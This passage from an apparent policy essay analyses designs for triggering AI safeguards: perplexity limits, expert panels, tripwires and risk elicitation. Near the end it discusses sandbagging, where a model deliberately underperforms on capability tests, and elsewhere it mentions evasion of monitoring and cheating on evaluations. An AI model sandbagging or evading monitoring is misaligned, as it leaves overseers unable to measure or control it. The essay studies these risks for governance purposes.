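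The last design does best, but only narrowly, and only if the experts wrongly clear no more than about 7% of the dangerous models that passed. Above that rate, the score alone would do better.

### A score alone: the perplexity proposal

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal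 a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

The suggested yardstick came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had made the case for it a week earlier. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a passage of N tokens,

- loss = −(1 ÷ N) × the sum of ln(probability given to each token that actually came next)
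- perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Lower perplexity is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that progress on this one task, next-token prediction, explains much of the progress in AI. He expects new "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, in a passage reproduced in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He does not claim to know what those capabilities will be.

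Perplexity has advantages as a trigger. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete. It can also give an earlier warning than any test of a finished model, because developers measure it after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for doing tasks well, comes later.

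That is also its main weakness. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a reply with his company's own figures, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't reflect anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index. On Epoch AI's similar scale, 22 points is about a year and a half of progress. o3 beat 94% of the virologists on SecureBio's test, but a limit based on loss could hardly have distinguished it from GPT-4o.

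A limit on loss can block the wrong model. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's reply, lists GPT-4.5 with a loss of about 0.876 and an index score of 137, and o3 with a loss of about 0.902. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the number without changing the model's abilities much. Companies divide text into tokens differently, for example. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 words equally well:

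- Model A: 1,300 tokens × a loss of 0.80 = 1,040
- Model B: 1,600 tokens × a loss of 0.65 = 1,040

Model B seems to be past Pachocki's window, and Model A well short of it, only because B uses shorter tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Several OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to correct, and dividing the total by the number of words would do it. That would not stop a company from gaming the measure. Companies normally want high benchmark scores, but a limit gives them a reason to make a model look weaker. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could easily worsen a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that sabotage would be easy, though he thinks most other measures are easier to game.

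The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. As Lorica notes, companies could also spend the pause finding better training methods, so the next model might be a bigger step than the one they postponed.

OpenAI's history supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that OpenAI's published perplexity curve changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. During that time, the best score on FrontierMath rose from under 2% to about 40%. The curve has since begun to improve quickly again, so perplexity may be a better guide to the next few years than to the last few.

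Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan also wants several measures, including overall ability, skill at evading monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The two companies' positions are closer than they appear in the exchange, but neither company has explained what a developer should do when the measures give conflicting results.

### Panels that must find the skill

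If experts must show that a skill is present, unclear evidence leads to no action. METR's staff had unusually good access to Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but they found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither they nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it. A panel with evidence this unclear will usually answer "not yet", and the developer will continue its work.

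A developer can also influence the verdict by choosing the experts or restricting what they see and publish. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other AI developers. Outsiders therefore cannot check METR's reasoning on the points that mattered most to it, though Anthropic's concern may well be valid and METR was free to disclose the removal.

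A panel alone leaves little lead time, because it needs a finished model to examine and mathematicians were much better at judging AI's finished work than at predicting when it would come. With a tripwire, the panel knows when to start, but the model stays in use while the experts deliberate. Between June and November 2026, the record on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose by more than 11 points. At that pace, the best models would gain four or five points during a two-month review. Combining a tripwire with a panel is also the easiest design to defeat, because safeguards require both a pass on the tripwire and confirmation by the panel. A developer can avoid the safeguards by preventing either one.

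Setting the tripwire well below the danger level buys time, but less than it did before the speed-up of 2024, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates to April. These are the warnings that a margin of seven points would give:

- at 8 points a year, the pace before the change: about ten months
- at 15 points a year, the pace after it: under six months
- at the pace of June to November 2026: about three months

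A company that needs six months to prepare should therefore define the margin in months and recalculate the score as the trend changes.

### Safeguards unless experts show the skill is absent

In the fourth design, safeguards begin when the score passes the mark and stay until experts put the probability below the bar. Anthropic did something close to this with Mythos 5.1, when it applied its lower level of biological safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. The review takes as long as before, but the delay now burdens the developer instead of the public. It also gives a company that wants the safeguards lifted a reason to grant the experts full access quickly.

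Developers can satisfy the rule without proving a negative, which they may object is impossible. In the worked example, the experts would have to lower the probability from 43% to under 10%. Evidence like METR's review of programming patches could persuade them to do so. If maintainers reject half of the patches that pass a benchmark's tests, there is good reason to doubt that the model can do a maintainer's job. The novice trial in biology would not have been enough, because its results were also compatible with a large benefit from AI.

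A developer could game this design by convening panels until one clears the model. If each panel has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, five independent panels have a 23% chance that at least one will. An outside body should therefore choose the experts, and every panel's verdict should count.

The other way is to keep the score below the threshold. A company might test a model with too little computing power or without useful tools. The model itself might also do badly on purpose, which is called *sandbagging*. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses a safety case for an AI agent with this problem. If the model can deliberately underperform, every statement about its ability contains an error that nobody can measure. The safety case therefore relies on controls that do not depend on measured ability, such as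 checks on the code the agent writes. Some basic safeguards should also apply to every powerful model, whatever its score.

The rule also needs to cover tests that give no usable result. METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating, so the model could have fallen above or below almost any threshold in that range. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Unless an unusable result counts as reaching the threshold, safeguards will become less likely to be triggered as models become more capable.

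A trigger can be something other than a test score. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, or can on its own complete software projects that take several weeks. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research in August is a rough measure of the first. Such triggers track the real danger more closely than test scores do, but they usually depend on records that only the company holds.

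### Turning scores into estimates of risk

The decision rule needs a value for M, and no benchmark provides one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises capability thresholds in general for serving as proxies for risk without specifying how likely or severe the harm would be. Experts can help fill this gap through *structured elicitation*, a set procedure for turning their opinions into probabilities.

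*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tried this with Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking challenges. The paper described a criminal group attacking a large American company and focused on one step, creating and installing malware after a successful phishing attack. Professional forecasters had already estimated that the group would succeed at this step 25% of the time without AI.

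The researchers chose five Cybench tasks that had taken the fastest human team between 7 minutes and 5½ hours. For each task, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely the group would be to succeed if that were the hardest task its AI could solve. The experts first answered alone and gave reasons. They then saw one another's answers, discussed them for five minutes, and answered again. The discussion was meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence without forcing agreement. The researchers averaged the final answers.

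| AI available to the criminals | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| The models of early 2025 | 30–35% |
| A model that saturates Cybench | 40–65% |

The experts were few and disagreed widely. Of 20 people invited, seven answered every question, and Murray and colleagues left out two experts' answers because those experts had misread the question. Real models also soon came close to the imagined one. Only four Cybench tasks are harder than the hardest one in the study, so a model that could do everything up to that level would score about 90%. The best score was 82% by the end of 2025.

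Even a wide range can be enough for a decision. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 attacks a year reach the malware stage, that half of those that get past it succeed, and that each success costs the victim $2 million. Suppose also that safeguards would cost $30 million and prevent all the harm that AI adds.

- success rises from 25% to 40%: 150 more pass the malware stage, $150 million in harm, so the bar is 30 ÷ 150 = 20%
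- success rises from 25% to 65%: 400 more pass, $400 million in harm, so the bar is 30 ÷ 400 = 7.5%

At 27%, the figure in the worked example, the company should act no matter which experts are right. At 16%, whether it should act depends on which experts are right, so a better study would be worth paying for.

A full risk model needs many such estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes models with tens of quantities, each of which experts estimate for five levels of AI ability, in two rounds. With 30 quantities, each expert would give 300 answers. Experts give a range as well as a best guess, to limit overconfidence. Regulators have long used similar methods for nuclear power plants, but there is little evidence about whether the estimates for AI are accurate. They may also be inaccurate in the way the biology forecasts were, where experts greatly overestimated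 how many beginners would succeed, with or without AI.

### The case against early triggers

With a bar of 10%, most alarms near the bar will be false. Even in the invented comparison above, 24 of the 42 alarms from the score alone are false. Each false alarm does some harm to the developer and its legitimate users, and a company that stops may fall behind one that does not. According to Constantin, OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

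False alarms can also make safeguards less effective. Suppose staff who have seen too many follow the rules only half the time. The safeguards then prevent half as much harm, and the bar doubles from 10% to 20%. If rivals without safeguards would cause half of the remaining harm anyway, the bar doubles again to 40%, and the company in the worked example should wait. This argument is serious because it uses the same rule as the case for acting early.

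One reply is that each safeguard should have its own bar because safeguards differ in cost. If full safeguards have a bar of 40% under these assumptions, a measure that prevents as much harm for a tenth of the cost has a bar of 4%. Few measures are that good, but closer monitoring or limiting a risky feature to vetted users may prevent much of the harm at fairly low cost. A probability of 27% would justify steps like these but not a halt to training. Agreed limits would also weaken the argument about rivals, which is OpenAI's main reason for wanting shared rules.

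Developers can protect trust by announcing a probability that AI has reached a skill instead of declaring that it has. If a company issues many warnings at about 27%, roughly a quarter of them should come true. Outsiders can check that record over time, and a company whose warnings come true much less often should lower its estimates.

Some decisions do not need an early trigger. Sarma and colleagues think that policies to help workers can respond to job losses and changes in productivity as they appear. A government cannot reverse the release of a pathogen, but it can still compensate or retrain workers if it acts a few months late.
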